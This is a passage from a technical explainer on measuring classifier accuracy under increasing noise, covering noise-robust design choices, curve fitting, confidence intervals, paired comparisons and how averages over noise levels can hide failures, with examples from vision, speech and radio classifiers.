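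Noise can also be stronger in some directions than in others. For a linear classifier, σ in the formula then becomes the standard deviation of the noise perpendicular to the boundary. Noise confined to pixels that the classifier ignores would not reduce its accuracy. Franceschi and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 photographs, with the same total strength for every image. Their estimate, which assumes that the boundary has no special relation to the noisy pixels, was fairly accurate. However, some images with many white pixels tolerated more noise than the estimate's upper limit. They suggest this is because white pixels are often background.

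Finally, the linear formula assumes that noise is equally likely to push an input towards the boundary or away from it. Nonlinear steps inside a network can turn zero-mean noise into a shift that always has the same direction, so every noisy input may drift towards the same label.

### The floor, and the collapse to one answer

When the noise is strong enough to hide the input completely, the answers no longer depend on it. If a share pₖ of the test inputs belongs to class k, and the classifier gives answer k with frequency qₖ, its accuracy is

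p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + ... + pₖqₖ

with one term for each class. With K equally frequent classes, this comes to chance level, 1/K, however the classifier distributes its answers. With unequal classes, the floor depends on which answers it prefers. Suppose 90% of the patients in a test set are healthy. A classifier that calls everyone healthy under strong noise scores 90%, one that calls everyone ill scores 10%, and one that answers at random scores 50%. None of them is using the input.

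Some early image networks did collapse to a single answer. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, added uniform noise to photographs from 16 equally frequent categories. They tested three networks and five people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. Raising the noise width from 0 to 0.1 had these effects:

| | Accuracy at width 0 | Accuracy at width 0.1 |
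|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 89.91% | 44.02% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.70% | 34.02% |
| AlexNet | 70.00% | 19.29% |
| People | 80.50% | 75.13% |

Without noise, two of the three networks were more accurate than people, but all three were much less accurate with it. The gap is easier to interpret by comparing the noise levels that produced similar accuracy. People's accuracy fell to about 46% at a noise width of 0.35, while AlexNet reached roughly the same accuracy at 0.06, GoogLeNet at 0.08 and VGG-16 at 0.10. People therefore tolerated noise 3.5 to 6 times as wide, or 11 to 15 dB stronger. These results are old and provide little information about current models.

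At a width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the images and GoogLeNet for 86%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 63%. Geirhos and colleagues measured how concentrated the answers were by their entropy, which is 4 bits if a classifier uses all 16 categories equally and 0 bits if it uses only one. For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, entropy was close to 0 at widths of 0.6 and above, while people continued to spread their answers across the categories.

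The networks' most frequent answers didn't match the categories that were most common in training, which a sensible guesser with no information would choose. These answers also usually differed between networks and between types of distortion. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the networks may have treated the noise as part of the object's texture, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the object. The accuracy curve could not have shown the collapse, because constant answers score the same as random guesses on this test set.

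Newer models can also drift towards one answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models questions such as "Is there a gray sphere in the image?" about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. As the noise increased, the models changed more of their answers from "Yes" to "No". In one evaluation, the correct answer to every question was "Yes", so accuracy fell towards 0% instead of the 50% expected from guessing.

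"No" is a reasonable answer when the noise hides the sphere, but it scores poorly here because the test set contains no questions for which it is correct. A model that always answered "No" would score 0% on this set, 50% on a set with equal numbers of both answers, and 100% on a set of questions about missing objects. Accuracy below chance therefore means that the noise has pushed the answers towards labels that are rare or absent in the test set, not that the classifier is worse than guessing in general.

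Of the three models, Qwen3-VL-8B did best on clean images, but Gaussian noise harmed it most. Llama-3.2-11B withstood that noise best, and LLaVA-7B was the most accurate under motion blur and glass blur. In a separate test on ordinary photographs, Fedzechkina and colleagues added noise only to the queried object. The models still gave "Yes" a fairly high probability, likely because the rest of the scene suggested that the object was there. Accuracy can therefore stay above the floor after the noise has hidden the object.

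An evaluator who saves the predicted labels at every noise level can detect all of this without running the model again, by counting how often each label appears and calculating accuracy separately for each true class.

### Why some networks lose less than others

According to the margin formula, a network can tolerate more noise if its inputs lie further from the boundary or if less noise reaches the layers that determine the class. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, looked for design choices that reduce the noise reaching those layers. They measured the accuracy of 1,174 pretrained image models on clean ImageNet photographs and on the same photographs with added Gaussian noise (σ between 0.1 and 0.22). They then compared each model's rank with and without noise, where rank 1 is the most accurate.

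The table shows four vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and process the patches together. All four are the same basic size, and each was trained with either the original recipe or a later one called AugReg.

| Recipe | Patch (pixels) | Image (pixels) | Clean | With noise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 384 | 84.20% | 54.91% | 302 → 657 |
| Original | 16 | 224 | 81.79% | 60.91% | 603 → 513 |
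| AugReg | 16 | 224 | 79.15% | 62.21% | 862 → 487 |
| AugReg | 32 | 224 | 74.90% | 58.44% | 1075 → 569 |

Clean accuracy can be a poor predictor of accuracy under noise. The first model scored 9.3 points higher than the last on clean images but 3.5 points lower with noise.

Image resolution accounts for part of this. With the original recipe, the 384-pixel model was 2.4 points more accurate than the 224-pixel model without noise and 6.0 points less accurate with it. Kim and colleagues explain that shrinking an image properly averages neighbouring pixels, which partly cancels independent noise but preserves smooth parts of the picture. Going from 384 to 224 pixels leaves about 34% of the noise energy in each pixel, a reduction of 4.7 dB. Adding noise after resizing removes this benefit. The effect also varies between models. For a larger transformer trained with the AugReg recipe, accuracy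 with noise was 76.6% at 224 pixels and 76.2% at 384.

A similar argument applies to the first layer, which computes each output from a square of pixels called its kernel. In a vision transformer, the kernel is the patch. If the layer roughly averages these pixels, the noise energy in its output falls with the square of the kernel's width, so doubling the width cuts that energy to a quarter. This calculation assumes that the kernel responds mainly to smooth patterns. Kim and colleagues checked this assumption on simple averaging filters, but a trained network also has filters for edges and fine texture.

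The rankings make large patches look better than they are. The AugReg model with 32-pixel patches rose by 506 places and the one with 16-pixel patches by 375, yet they lost almost the same amount of accuracy, 16.5 and 16.9 points. The 16-pixel model was still more accurate under noise. Among base-size AugReg models first trained on a larger dataset, those with patches of 8, 16 and 32 pixels lost 12.3, 13.3 and 15.4 points, so the loss grew with patch size. Yet their ranks improved by 27, 65 and 327 places. A model that starts near the bottom can overtake many others just by losing less accuracy than they do. Kim and colleagues recommend the 32-pixel model from the second group as an example of robust design, but it scored 65.3% with noise, compared with 71.2% for the 16-pixel model.

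In controlled experiments, which give better evidence for the kernel effect, they trained versions of ResNet-50 with different kernel sizes and image resolutions on five smaller datasets. Accuracy on noisy images rose with larger kernels and lower resolutions.

The evidence on pooling is stronger still, because it comes from experiments that changed only the pooling layer. A pooling layer reduces a small window of values to one number, usually their average or their maximum. Averaging n values divides the variance of independent noise by n and introduces no consistent error. Taking the maximum tends to select values with positive noise, so the result is too high on average. In a simulation with four equal values and noise of σ = 1, the maximum was too high by 1.03 on average, and its mean squared error was 1.55, compared with 0.25 for averaging. This upward bias is smaller if one value in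 the window is clearly the largest, because the maximum then usually picks the same value with or without noise.

Replacing maximum with average pooling near the input of ResNet-50 raised accuracy on noisy test images from 27.3% to 43.1% for aircraft, from 42.2% to 51.2% for cars and from 41.8% to 49.3% for pets. It made almost no difference for birds (26.1% and 26.8%). In a variant of the network, the same replacement raised accuracy on noisy aircraft images from 31.5% to 44.8%, while accuracy on clean images changed only from 68.8% to 69.6%. Maximum pooling also turns zero-mean noise into a consistent upward shift, which may contribute to the collapse to one answer.

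Kim and colleagues also traced much of the noise sensitivity of CLIP models to normalisation. CLIP divides pixel values by about 0.26, whereas many other transformers divide by 0.5. Fine-tuning one CLIP model on pet photographs with the larger divisor raised its accuracy on noisy images from 70.2% to 77.3%, and the same change raised another's from 54.0% to 75.6%. They argue that a smaller divisor amplifies the noise. This explanation is incomplete, because the smaller divisor amplifies the picture by the same factor and leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. The scale must also affect how the pretrained network responds or what it learns in fine-tuning.

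### Straight lines, logistic curves and midpoints

To justify using ranks, Kim and colleagues assume that accuracy falls almost linearly with noise strength within the tested range. Their measurements can't confirm this, because they have only one clean and one noisy result per model, and any two points lie on a straight line. The assumption affects estimates of where two models' accuracies cross. For the first and last models in the table above, a linear fall puts the crossing at 72% of the tested noise strength. If the losses instead grow with σ², as the margin formula predicts for weak noise, the crossing is at 85%. Neither estimate should be extended to stronger noise, since a straight line eventually gives an accuracy below zero.

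An s-shaped curve is a better description of a whole sweep. Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, fitted a logistic function, which in simplified notation is

A(σ) = a_min + (a_max − a_min) / (1 + e^((σ − μ)/s))

Here a_max is the highest accuracy, a_min is the floor, and μ is the midpoint noise level, at which accuracy is halfway between the two. For a ten-class classifier with a clean accuracy of 90%, the halfway accuracy is 50%. The parameter s sets the width of the fall, with about three quarters of the drop in accuracy happening between μ − 2s and μ + 2s. Fitting the curve has an advantage over picking the tested noise level closest to the halfway point, because the fit gives less weight to uncertain measurements and provides an error estimate for μ.

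Borras and colleagues developed this measure for noise inside a network, such as errors in analogue computing hardware. In their main experiments, they trained a new network at every noise level, so their curves do not describe one fixed classifier. Emonds, Xi and Fröning (2024), in *Implications of Noise in Resistive Memory on Deep Neural Networks*, applied the same function to networks they trained once and then tested with increasing rates of random bit flips in memory. This is closer to a noise sweep, although the input images were clean.

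A logistic function of σ can fit accuracy poorly when the noise is in the input. If all inputs have margin m, accuracy is Φ(m/σ), which reaches its midpoint of 75% at σ = 1.48m. A logistic curve with the same limits, midpoint and slope at the midpoint gives only 92% at σ = 0, where the true value is 100%, and it approaches the floor too quickly. Fitting the logistic function to the logarithm of σ removes the error at zero and reduces the error at strong noise. Some benchmarks use an asymmetric Gompertz curve instead.

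The floor in the fit should be the accuracy at which the classifier levels off, which may not be 1/K. Borras and colleagues found an extreme exception when they multiplied values inside a network by random noise during training and testing. Some layers learned to produce values that worked almost like on-off switches, and accuracy on a ten-class task fell by no more than 10 points even at σ = 10¹⁰. Because accuracy never came near 1/K, or 10%, they compared layers by the lowest accuracy reached instead of the midpoint. If a sweep ends before accuracy levels off, the data can't determine the floor, and the midpoint depends on a guess about it.

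A high midpoint also doesn't imply high accuracy. Emonds and colleagues compared four VGG networks of different depths. The shallowest had the lowest clean accuracy but the highest midpoint, at 2.2 bit flips per million bits, compared with 1.2 for the deepest. They attribute this to its having fewer stored values in which errors can occur. The midpoint is the noise level at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its clean value to its floor, so it is informative only alongside those two values.

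## Estimating accuracy at each noise level

The accuracy measured at a noise level is an estimate, because another test set or another draw of the noise would give a slightly different number. With 1,000 test inputs and an accuracy near 50%, the typical error is about 1.6 percentage points. An error that size can create a false dip in the accuracy curve or reverse the order of two similar classifiers.

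### Two sources of error

If an evaluator adds fresh noise of the same strength to one input thousands of times, the classifier labels the input correctly in some share p of the draws. For a linear classifier, p is Φ(m/σ) from the previous section. Since p differs between inputs, the measured accuracy depends on which inputs are in the test set. It also depends on the noise drawn, because most sweeps use one draw per input and record only whether the answer was right.

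Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the same two sources for language models, which can answer one question differently each time. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is

total variance = variance of p between inputs + average of p(1 − p)

Wang points out that ordinary classifiers have little of the second kind because they normally give one fixed answer to each input. In a noise sweep, however, the added noise changes the input, so the formula still applies, with the noise draw replacing the language model's random choice of words.

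With one draw per input, the two terms add up to a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. For n inputs, the standard error is

SE = √(a(1 − a)/n)

With 1,000 inputs and 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.58 points, so the 95% interval is about ±3.1 points (1.96 standard errors each way). At 90% accuracy, the interval is ±1.9 points. Narrowing the interval at 50% accuracy to ±1 point would take about 9,600 inputs. The standard error formula fails near 0% and 100% accuracy. For example, it gives a standard error of zero for a classifier that makes no errors. A Wilson interval is a better choice in that range.

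### What repeated draws can and can't do

Drawing the noise K times for each input divides the second term by K but leaves the first unchanged. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of p is then 1/12 and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6. For 1,000 inputs, this gives:

| Draws per input | Standard error (points) |
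|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1.00 |
| Unlimited | 0.91 |

Four noise draws on each of 1,000 inputs give as precise an estimate as one draw on each of 2,000 inputs, but take twice as much computing. If more labelled inputs are available, using them is therefore better than adding draws per input.

The benefit of extra draws also depends on the noise level. In the previous section's made-up test set with three margins, the draws contribute about 10% of the variance at σ = 0.25 and 88% at σ = 2. With 1,000 inputs, using ten draws per input instead of one would lower the standard error from 0.97 to 0.93 points at σ = 0.25, and from 1.41 to 0.64 points at σ = 2. If the classifier gives the same answer for every noisy input, every p is 0 or 1 and extra draws don't lower the standard error.

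Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, used ten noisy copies of each input on a simple two-dimensional dataset and found that more copies did not significantly improve the estimate. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they used one. Their 95% intervals come from repeating the whole experiment, including training, so the intervals describe a training method rather than one fixed classifier. Training can add considerable variation. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, saw scores on one benchmark range over 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions of a language model.

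Repeated draws can lead to two mistakes. The first is treating ten draws on each of 1,000 inputs as 10,000 independent results. In Miller's example, this gives a standard error of 0.5 points, half the correct value. The second is running the sweep with several random seeds and reporting only the spread between runs, which omits the uncertainty from the choice of inputs. At σ = 0.25 in the three-margin example, that spread would be 0.30 points, while the full standard error is 0.97 points. The spread between runs is the right figure only for claims about these particular inputs, and most claims are about future inputs of the same kind.

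All of these formulas assume separate noise for each input. Some code resets the random seed before every image, which gives all the images the same noise pattern. An unlucky pattern can then lower accuracy on many images at once, and adding more images doesn't average out the resulting error in the estimate.

### Intervals for all ten levels

A 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy at one noise level. If the errors at ten levels were independent, the chance that all ten intervals contained the true accuracies would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. These intervals are enough for a claim about a single level that the evaluator chose in advance. A claim about the shape of the curve, or about a level that stood out in the results, requires wider intervals that have a 95% chance of all containing the true accuracies.

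The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to get intervals that jointly cover the true accuracies at all ten noise levels with at least 95% confidence. It divides the permitted 5% error rate by ten, so each level gets a 99.5% interval. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.81, which widens an interval of ±3.1 points to about ±4.4.

Bonferroni intervals are wider than necessary if the errors at different levels tend to go in the same direction, as they do when a sweep uses the same inputs at every level. Like Bonferroni, a sup-t band uses one multiplier for all levels, but it accounts for this correlation by taking the multiplier from the distribution of the largest error among them. With perfectly correlated errors the multiplier returns to 1.96, as Zivich, Cole and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons*.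 For ten levels near 50% accuracy, the joint interval is therefore between ±3.1 and ±4.4 points, and usually close to ±4.4 because mild correlation makes little difference.

The sup-t band has a clearer advantage over the Bonferroni band when the evaluator adds noise levels to locate a steep fall in accuracy. Zivich and colleagues plotted the effect of an HIV treatment against patients' initial immune-cell counts. Going from 50 points to 1,000 raised the Bonferroni multiplier from 3.29 to 4.06, while the sup-t multiplier stayed at about 2.80. Neighbouring points carry nearly the same information, so adding more hardly widens the sup-t band.

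### Why the sweep average looks more certain

Averaging ten accuracies cancels some of their errors. If all ten levels have 50% accuracy and independent errors, the standard error of the sweep average is 1.58/√10, or 0.5 points. If the errors are perfectly correlated, nothing cancels and it stays at 1.58. In general it is

1.58 × √((1 + 9r)/10)

where r is the average correlation between the results at two different levels.

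A sweep that uses the same inputs throughout falls between these limits, because a test set with too many hard inputs lowers accuracy at every level. Suppose again that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each input has the same p at all ten levels. The correlation is then 1/3 and the standard error is 1.0 points, twice the figure for independent levels. (It equals the standard error for ten draws at one level, since in this example the ten levels are ten draws.)

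The 95% interval for the average is then about ±2 points, while the joint intervals for the separate levels are more than twice as wide. The narrower interval applies only to the average, not to the accuracy at any one level.

Some evaluators draw one noise pattern per input and multiply it by each σ. This makes the curve smoother and can make comparisons between neighbouring levels more precise. It also raises the correlation between the accuracy estimates at different levels, so the sweep average becomes less precise.

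### Comparing classifiers on matched inputs

Two classifiers tested on the same inputs tend to misclassify the same ones. Comparing their answers input by input removes much of this shared variation from the estimated difference in their accuracy.

Suppose classifier A scores 80% at some level and classifier B scores 77%, both on the same 1,000 inputs. If the evaluator treats these as separate results, the difference is 3 ± 3.6 points and could easily be chance. But suppose that only A is right on 60 inputs, only B is right on 30, and on the other 910 both are right or both are wrong. The standard error of the difference then depends on the 90 disagreements:

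√(0.060 + 0.030 − 0.030²)/√1,000 = 0.94 points

The difference is now 3 ± 1.9 points, which is good evidence that A is better at this level. Wang estimates that on a coding test with 164 questions, two language models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to reach the usual significance threshold without pairing, or by 8 points with pairing. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

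The evaluator can use the same noise draws, as well as the same inputs, for every classifier. This doesn't change the expected difference in accuracy between two classifiers, but it reduces the variance of the estimated difference if they tend to succeed on the same draws. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) did the equivalent for language models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* by giving the models the same random seed. In their experiments, this reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) cites work from 1992 on the same technique in simulation, where it is called "common random numbers".

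The saving in a noise sweep may be smaller. For two linear classifiers, the same noise produces shifts whose correlation is the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors. If the vectors are at right angles, matching the noise gives no benefit beyond that of matching the inputs. Matching the noise is still worth doing because it takes almost no extra work. Wang's formulas for paired models assume independent draws, so with matched draws the evaluator should calculate the variance directly from the differences.

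Noisy images need to be saved without lossy compression, as Jawaid and colleagues did. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that accuracy on one set of images with strong Gaussian noise was 57% when the noise was added in memory and 10% on compressed files. This 47-point gap is far larger than the sampling error in any test of reasonable size.

### A procedure for the whole sweep

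Resampling whole inputs, a form of the bootstrap, gives all of these error estimates from one set of stored predictions.

1. Assign a random seed to every combination of input, noise level and draw, and use the same seeds for every classifier.
2. Store the true label and the predicted label for each combination. A sweep with 1,000 inputs, ten levels and one draw produces 10,000 rows per classifier.
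3. Pick 1,000 inputs at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the rows of each chosen input, across levels, draws and classifiers.
4. Recalculate the ten accuracies, the sweep average and the differences between classifiers.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The standard deviation of each quantity over the repeats is its standard error.
6. For a sup-t band, take each repeat and divide the change in accuracy at each level by that level's standard error. Keep the largest of the ten, ignoring signs. The 95th percentile of these values replaces 1.96.

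*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) applies this method to forecasts, with forecast horizons (days or months ahead) in place of noise levels. In its simulations with independent observations, the joint bands had close to the intended coverage even with many horizons.

Resampling each level separately would break the link between levels and make the estimated error of the sweep average too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids the same mistake by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. If the inputs come in groups, such as frames from one video or recordings of one speaker, the evaluator should resample whole groups. Miller found that allowing for groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on a reading test with several questions per passage.

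The evaluator can calculate the standard error of the sweep average alone without a bootstrap, by averaging each input's ten results, taking the standard deviation of those 1,000 averages, and dividing by √1,000.

### Dips and the lowest level

Accuracy sometimes dips at one noise level and recovers at the next, noisier one. Suppose a classifier scores 57% at level 6 and 60% at level 7. The evaluator can compare the two levels as they would compare two classifiers. If 180 inputs are right only at level 7 and 150 only at level 6, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, so the 3-point dip is about 1.7 standard errors. Ten levels have nine neighbouring pairs where a dip could appear, and the Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons requires about 2.8 standard errors, so this dip could well be due to chance.

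Repeated draws help much more here than in estimating the accuracy at one level. If each input has nearly the same p at both levels, the choice of inputs barely affects the difference, and almost all of the error comes from the draws. Ten fresh draws per input would cut the standard error from 1.8 to about 0.6 points. The evaluator should leave the original draws out of this check, because they are the reason for suspecting level 6. If the dip persists, it may still come from a peculiarity of the test set, which only new inputs can rule out, or from a mistake in the code that adds the noise.

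The lowest of the ten measured accuracies is also too low on average, because a level is more likely to have the lowest measurement if its error is negative. If all ten true accuracies are 50%, the lowest measured value averages 47.6% with independent errors and 48.0% with the correlation of 1/3 from the earlier example. The bias nearly disappears if one level is clearly the worst, as the strongest noise usually is. It matters most where the curve is flat, and it can also make a crossing level appear too early.

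This is the reverse of the "winner's curse", in which the best of several measured results is too high on average. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared corrections for the winner's curse in simulated experiments. The uncorrected estimate worked best when the true differences were large, and cross-fitting worked best when they were small. In a sweep, cross-fitting means using half of the inputs to find the noise level with the lowest accuracy, measuring accuracy at that level on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results.

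A simple bootstrap of the minimum makes the bias worse, because resampling adds a second layer of random error to the first. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) describe this problem in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, which studies how much accuracy varies between groups of people. They simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy, and the uncorrected 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups missed the true value every time. For a noise sweep, the joint band gives a safer limit. With 95% confidence, the true accuracy at the worst tested level is no lower than the lowest point of the band.

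## What the average over ten levels can hide

Two classifiers with the same average over the ten noise levels can fail at different levels, and a classifier with a high average can fail completely at one level. In the average, a gain at one level cancels an equal loss at another. Published results on speech and radio signals contain many such cancellations, and the choice of levels often changes the average more than the choice of classifier does.

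### Three invented classifiers

The classifiers in this table are invented. They sort inputs into ten equally frequent classes, so chance accuracy is 10%. The noise gets stronger from level 1 to level 10.

| Level | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 97% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 97% |
| 3 | 97% | 85% | 97% |
| 4 | 97% | 82% | 97% |
| 5 | 96% | 78% | 20% |
| 6 | 95% | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 93% | 68% | 97% |
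| 8 | 40% | 63% | 97% |
| 9 | 14% | 58% | 97% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% | 97% |
| Average | 73.8% | 73.8% | 89.3% |

Over levels 1 to 7, A averages 96.3% accuracy and B 80.6%, so B makes about five times as many errors. Over levels 8 to 10, B averages 58.0% and A only 21.3%. A suits a device that rarely receives very noisy inputs, and B suits one that has to give a rough answer in any conditions. If inputs are spread evenly within each group of levels, A makes fewer errors overall as long as less than 30% of the inputs come from levels 8 to 10.

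The tie depends on where the sweep stops. Without level 10, A would average 80.9% and B 76.1%.

A's accuracy also falls more suddenly. It is only five points lower at level 7 than at level 1, then drops by 53 points at the next level. B's accuracy declines steadily, so a user would notice the problem earlier.

C has the best average by 15.5 points, but at level 5 it is the worst of the three by 58 points. Its failure there lowers its average by only 7.7 points. Accuracy usually falls as noise grows, but some designs make a failure in the middle of a sweep possible. The radio classifier in *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* (2026) estimates how noisy a signal is and gives most weight to a sub-model trained for that range of noise. With three sub-models, its accuracy dropped below that of a single model at 8 dB, although it was better on average. The paper attributes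 such dips, which were minor, unlike C's, to uncertainty at the boundaries between sub-models.

### What an average guarantees

Write the sweep average M as a fraction, so that the ten accuracies add up to 10M. Nine of them can add up to at most 9, so the lowest is at least 10M − 9, or zero if that is negative:

lowest accuracy ≥ max(0, 10M − 9)

At M = 0.90 the guarantee is zero, because nine perfect levels and one with no correct answers average 90%.

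A similar argument limits the number of bad levels. Suppose a share f of the levels have an accuracy of t or less. The others can't exceed 1, so M is at most ft + (1 − f), which rearranges to

f ≤ (1 − M)/(1 − t)

For ten levels and t = 0.5, the two bounds give:

| Sweep average | Lowest accuracy is at least | Levels at or below 50%, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 0 |
| 98% | 80% | 0 |
| 95% | 50% | 1 |
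| 90% | 0% | 2 |
| 80% | 0% | 4 |
| 73.8% | 0% | 5 |

An average in the high nineties limits how low accuracy can be at any one level, but an average of 90% or below is possible even when the classifier fails completely at one level.

If accuracy is known not to exceed c at any noisy level, replacing 1 with c in the argument tightens both bounds. The lowest accuracy is at least 10M − 9c, and the share of levels with accuracy at or below t is at most (c − M)/(c − t). With M = 0.90 and c = 0.95, the lowest accuracy is at least 45%, and at most one level can have accuracy at or below 50%.

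Clean accuracy is the natural choice of ceiling, but measured accuracy can exceed it, because weak noise sometimes raises accuracy slightly and sampling error can too. The guarantee is very sensitive to small errors in the ceiling or in M. Raising the ceiling from 95% to 96% lowers the guarantee from 45% to 36%, and a one-point error in M changes it by ten points.

If accuracy never rises as noise grows, M also sets a lower bound on the accuracy at each level. Accuracy can't exceed 1 at the levels before j, or the accuracy at j at the levels after it, so the accuracy at level j is at least (10M − j + 1)/(11 − j). An average of 90% guarantees at least 83% at level 5, 67% at level 8 and 50% at level 9, but still nothing at level 10. However, C doesn't meet this assumption, and confirming that a classifier does requires its individual accuracies.

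### Levels that are too easy or too hard

Suppose two classifiers average 70% and 64% over ten levels. An evaluator adds five levels with noise so strong that both score 10%. The averages fall to 50% and 46%, and the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4. In general, adding k levels at which both classifiers score the same multiplies their gap by 10/(10 + k), because the same total difference is divided by more levels.

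Adding easy levels on which both classifiers score equally also shrinks the gap, but it raises both averages. Adding five levels at which both score 98% would bring the averages to 79.3% and 75.3%. A reader could mistake the higher figures for better robustness.

Adding noise levels can also change which classifier ranks first. Suppose an evaluator adds five levels of weaker noise to the sweep of A and B, and A scores 98% and B 90% on each. A then has the higher average, 81.9% to 79.2%. If the five new levels have stronger noise instead, and A stays at 10% while B keeps losing five points per level, B has the higher average, 61.9% to 52.5%. Changing the spacing of the levels can have a similar effect.

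Correcting for chance solves only part of this problem. The usual formula for K equally frequent classes is

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K)

The rescaling turns chance level into 0% and leaves 100% unchanged. A's accuracy falls from 10% to 0% at level 10 and from 14% to 4.4% at level 9.

The correction is useful for comparing tasks with different numbers of classes because it removes the points that come from guessing. Without it, if a classifier is guessing at half the levels of a sweep, those levels contribute 25 points to its average on a two-class task but only 5 points on a ten-class task.

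Within one task, though, the correction only rescales accuracy. A and B still tie, now at 70.9%. Every gap on a ten-class task grows by 11%, and adding k noise levels at which both classifiers are at the floor still multiplies the average gap by 10/(10 + k). The correction also uses the wrong floor when the classes are unequal in size, because it subtracts 1/K instead of the majority-class baseline.

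### Speech: an average that stops at 0 dB

Researchers can avoid arguments about the noise range by agreeing on one. Users of the Aurora-2 digit test, for example, usually average accuracy over the levels from 20 to 0 dB. The test speech consists of 4,004 utterances from 52 women and 52 men, according to *Transfer Learning-Based Deep Residual Learning for Speech Recognition* (2025). The noisiest training data are at 5 dB. The test has two noisier levels, 0 dB and −5 dB, and the standard average includes only the 0 dB level.

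*An Adaptive Psychoacoustic Model for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2016) reports the full range for a recogniser trained on clean speech. Its results for two noise types show what omitting that level can hide.

| Noise level (SNR) | Exhibition hall | Airport |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.72% | 99.28% |
| 20 dB | 97.72% | 98.39% |
| 15 dB | 94.63% | 97.20% |
| 10 dB | 89.20% | 94.48% |
| 5 dB | 76.55% | 83.63% |
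| 0 dB | 54.92% | 59.44% |
| −5 dB | 28.48% | 24.19% |
| Average, 20 to 0 dB | 82.60% | 86.63% |

The recogniser does 4 points better on average in airport noise than in exhibition-hall noise, and it does better at each of the five levels averaged. At −5 dB, which is not in the average, it does 4.3 points worse in airport noise.

An average also understates improvements that occur in only part of the range. *Feature Normalisation for Robust Speech Recognition* (2015) tested several methods for reducing the effect of noise and averaged accuracy over the same 20 to 0 dB range. One method raised the average by 5.96 points but raised accuracy at 5 dB by 11.76 points. Accuracy at 20 dB had little room to improve because the listed values were already about 97 to 98%.

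Not every paper follows this convention. *Role of non-linear data processing on speech recognition task* (2019) also uses Aurora-2 but tests only clean speech and speech at 20, 15 and 10 dB. Over those four conditions, the recogniser in the table would average 95.3% in exhibition-hall noise instead of 82.6%. Two papers can therefore report averages almost 13 points apart for the same recogniser on the same test.

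### Radio: twenty levels from −20 to 18 dB

The RadioML 2016.10a dataset, used for recognising the modulation of radio signals, has a fixed set of 20 noise levels. O'Shea and West generated it in 2016 with software that simulates radio transmission. It contains 1,000 signals for each of 11 modulation schemes at each level, and chance accuracy is 9.09%. *AI/ML-Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, compares models by a single average accuracy over all schemes and levels.

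*HFEMCNet* (2026) gives the accuracy at each noise level for 14 networks and the average for 13 of them. The network it proposes, also called HFEMCNet, has the highest average, at 62.61%, but its accuracy is within ten points of that average at only two levels. It is below 38% at the seven noisiest levels and above 90% at the ten quietest.

Two of the other networks, 1DCNN-PF and MCNET, are a real counterpart to A and B:

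| Noise level (SNR) | 1DCNN-PF | MCNET |
|---|---|---|
| 18 dB | 87.86% | 83.09% |
| 10 dB | 88.64% | 84.95% |
| 0 dB | 80.73% | 77.95% |
| −4 dB | 61.86% | 62.41% |
| −6 dB | 43.59% | 52.73% |
| −8 dB | 25.55% | 38.86% |
| −10 dB | 15.45% | 24.36% |
| −12 dB | 11.82% | 16.23% |
| −20 dB | 9.09% | 9.32% |
| Average, all 20 levels | 56.80% | 56.30% |

The ten-level averages for 1DCNN-PF and MCNET differ by half a point. At −2 dB and above, 1DCNN-PF leads by an average of 4.4 points, but at −8 dB MCNET leads by 13.3 points. With 2,200 test signals per level, the standard error of each accuracy is at most about one point, so sampling error can't explain the gap at −8 dB.

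The noisiest levels barely distinguish the networks. At −20 dB, all 14 score between 9% and 10%. The quietest levels can be almost as uninformative. *Cross-Validated Cross-Channel Self-Attention and Denoising for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Suman and Qu, 2026) compares a new network with an older one, DAE, on RadioML 2018.01a, a newer dataset with 24 modulation schemes and 26 levels from −20 to 30 dB. The new network led by 19.0 points at −6 dB, but both were near chance at the four noisiest levels and scored about 97 to 98% at the ten quietest. The gap averages 4.8 points over all 26 levels and 10.1 points over the 12 levels in between.

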